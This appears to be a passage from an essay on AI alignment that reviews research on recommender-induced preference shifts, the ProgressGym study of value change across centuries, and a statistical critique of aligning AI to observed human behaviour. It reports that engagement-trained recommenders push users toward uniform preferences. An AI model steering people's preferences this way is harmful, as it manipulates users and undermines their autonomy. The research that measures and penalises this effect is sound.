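A model that lacks a recent fact can get it from a newspaper, but nobody can look up whether an old value is still right. An alternative to relying on old values is to estimate what today's users would have wanted if the system had not influenced them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try this for services that recommend content in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

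They describe a user's current preferences by a list of numbers u and an item by a list x, so that the product u·x is the item's value to that user. The service never sees u. It sees only which items it offered and which one the user chose. To get from choices to preferences, the method needs an assumption about how people choose, and the paper uses

P(user chooses x) ∝ e^(β u·x)

where the items are equally common among those on offer and a higher β means that the user chooses the most valuable item more consistently. Suppose a user who is offered one football video and one cookery video picks football 73% of the time. If β is 1, football is worth 1 point more to this user than cookery. If β is 2, the same choices imply a difference of only half a point.

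A neural network learns to estimate a user's next preferences from the full history of what the service has offered and what the user has chosen. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the analyst lets it offer some items, simulates the user's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats. Carroll and colleagues approximate having no recommender with one that offers random items, and call the preference changes that would occur under it "natural preference shifts".

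The method needs a log of offers as well as choices, preferably from many different recommenders, because the network has to predict how people would respond to offers they have not seen. Carroll and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network's estimates were almost as good as those from a calculation that used the exact rule by which the simulated preferences changed.

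In the same simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed most users towards the same preferences. A penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences reduced this effect, but also lowered the engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28. When the researchers trained recommenders on the network's simulated users instead of the true ones, the network scored the unpenalised recommender at 7.17 on a combined measure, more than double its true score of 3.36. It still gave a higher score to the penalised recommender, whose true score was 15.52.

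The remaining weakness is the baseline. A stream of random items may also change people's tastes, and the users in the log may have used earlier recommenders for years. A service could check part of the estimate by showing random items to a small group of real users but, like any short holdout, this would not remove the effects of earlier recommendations.

### The values of earlier generations

Old text is a record of values that no present system can change, as uninfluenceable learning requires of a goal. It may also be the only large record of values that AI has not shaped. People who talk to chatbots every day may adopt some of the chatbots' opinions, and a developer who asks them what they value would then record those opinions as human preferences. A 2021 cutoff excludes this influence but not that of recommender systems, which had already been choosing people's news for years.

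The usual reply is that old values include mistakes people have since corrected. Text from before 1800 comes from societies that mostly accepted slavery. The hospital formula counts all drift as an error in the old records, but when values change, the old view may have been the mistake. People may also change their minds both for good reasons and because of AI, and a record of their new opinions does not distinguish the two causes.

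This reply is decisive against using very old values but much weaker against a cutoff of 2021, because records up to then include the abolition of slavery and miss only a few years of moral change. But the loss will grow, and even recent text offers little guidance on some questions. In 2021, few people had reason to ask whether a company may sell a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead mother. A system could try to infer an answer from what people said about grief, consent and fraud, but different principles may lead to different answers, and nobody from that period can say which should prevail.

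*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning how values change instead of copying the values of a single date. The researchers worry that AI systems trained on present opinions could reinforce those opinions and make it harder for people to correct their mistakes, a problem they call lock-in. Their collection contains 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. They used it to adapt two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, to each of nine centuries, and treated the resulting 18 models as stand-ins for people of those centuries.

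In the experiments, an AI system goes through the centuries in order and learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in. One task tests how closely the system follows the changing values, and another how well it predicts later ones. In the third task, the stand-in also learns from the AI system's outputs, as people might, and the experimenters measure whether values still move towards those of later centuries.

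Qiu and colleagues compared systems that simply update to the latest preferences with systems that continue the trend. If approval of a practice fell from 80% in one century to 60% in the next, a system that continues the trend might aim for 40%. On the prediction task, the best system was one that simply updated. It scored 31.7, while the best trend-following system trained with the same method scored 31.3. With another training method, following a trend did better. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

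A more basic problem is that the models are imperfect stand-ins for people of the past. Llama 3 had read modern text before it saw any from the 13th century, and Qiu and colleagues report that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Models trained from scratch, like TypewriterLM, would be better in this respect, but there is much less text from the earliest centuries. More than two thirds of the ProgressGym text also comes from a single collection of legal documents, so a model trained on it learns more about judges and legislators than about everyone else.

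Qiu and colleagues give a system a higher score for progress when it comes closer to the values of later centuries. This treats every later change in values as an improvement, although they say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. If people's values had become worse in some respect, a system that helped to prevent this would lose points.

### The statistical case against copying people

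Old records and estimated preferences both start from what people have written or chosen. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should avoid training AI systems to match observed human behaviour before release unless they have to. Their main example of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

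Part of their argument concerns the bias term in the hospital formula. The people who rate a model's answers are not a random sample of humanity, some decline to answer, and many favour whichever option comes first or last. A million more ratings collected in the same way would contain the same biases. The system's earlier answers also affect how people judge later ones. An early cutoff removes only this influence, because the people who wrote the books in Harvard Library were not a random sample of the people of 1913 either.

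Rodemann and colleagues also point out that people break rules they accept. Most people agree that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, but in experiments with many options they often break this rule. A system that copies their choices will copy these inconsistencies. Copying people may also keep a system from discovering anything they have missed. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go without any human games, became stronger than the version trained on them.

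Their alternative is to start from principles that people state in advance, or to inspect a trained model and correct it openly. To support this, they compare two methods a language model can use to choose words. One method scored higher on resemblance to human text, and the other scored higher on a measure based on coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency. This is a good argument against using resemblance as a measure of quality. But the experiment relies on human judgements to show which method is better, and those judgements are also observed behaviour.

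Principles alone also leave most questions open. The three comparisons between three options can be answered in eight ways. The rule about x, y and z excludes the two that are circular and leaves six, each a different ranking. The rule doesn't favour any of these rankings, so a developer has to find out which one people hold. This seems the best answer to Rodemann and colleagues, and it is compatible with their call for a middle ground. They also acknowledge that training on ratings from a specific group can make a small model more useful to that group than a larger one.

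Better sampling can reduce some of the biases that Rodemann and colleagues describe, and surveying people before they use a system can prevent it from affecting their answers. Rodemann and colleagues also cite a finding that the preferences people revealed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. A developer could repeat such a survey every year with a random sample of people who had not used the model being trained. Their answers would be recent and not influenced by that model, although most respondents would have used other models.
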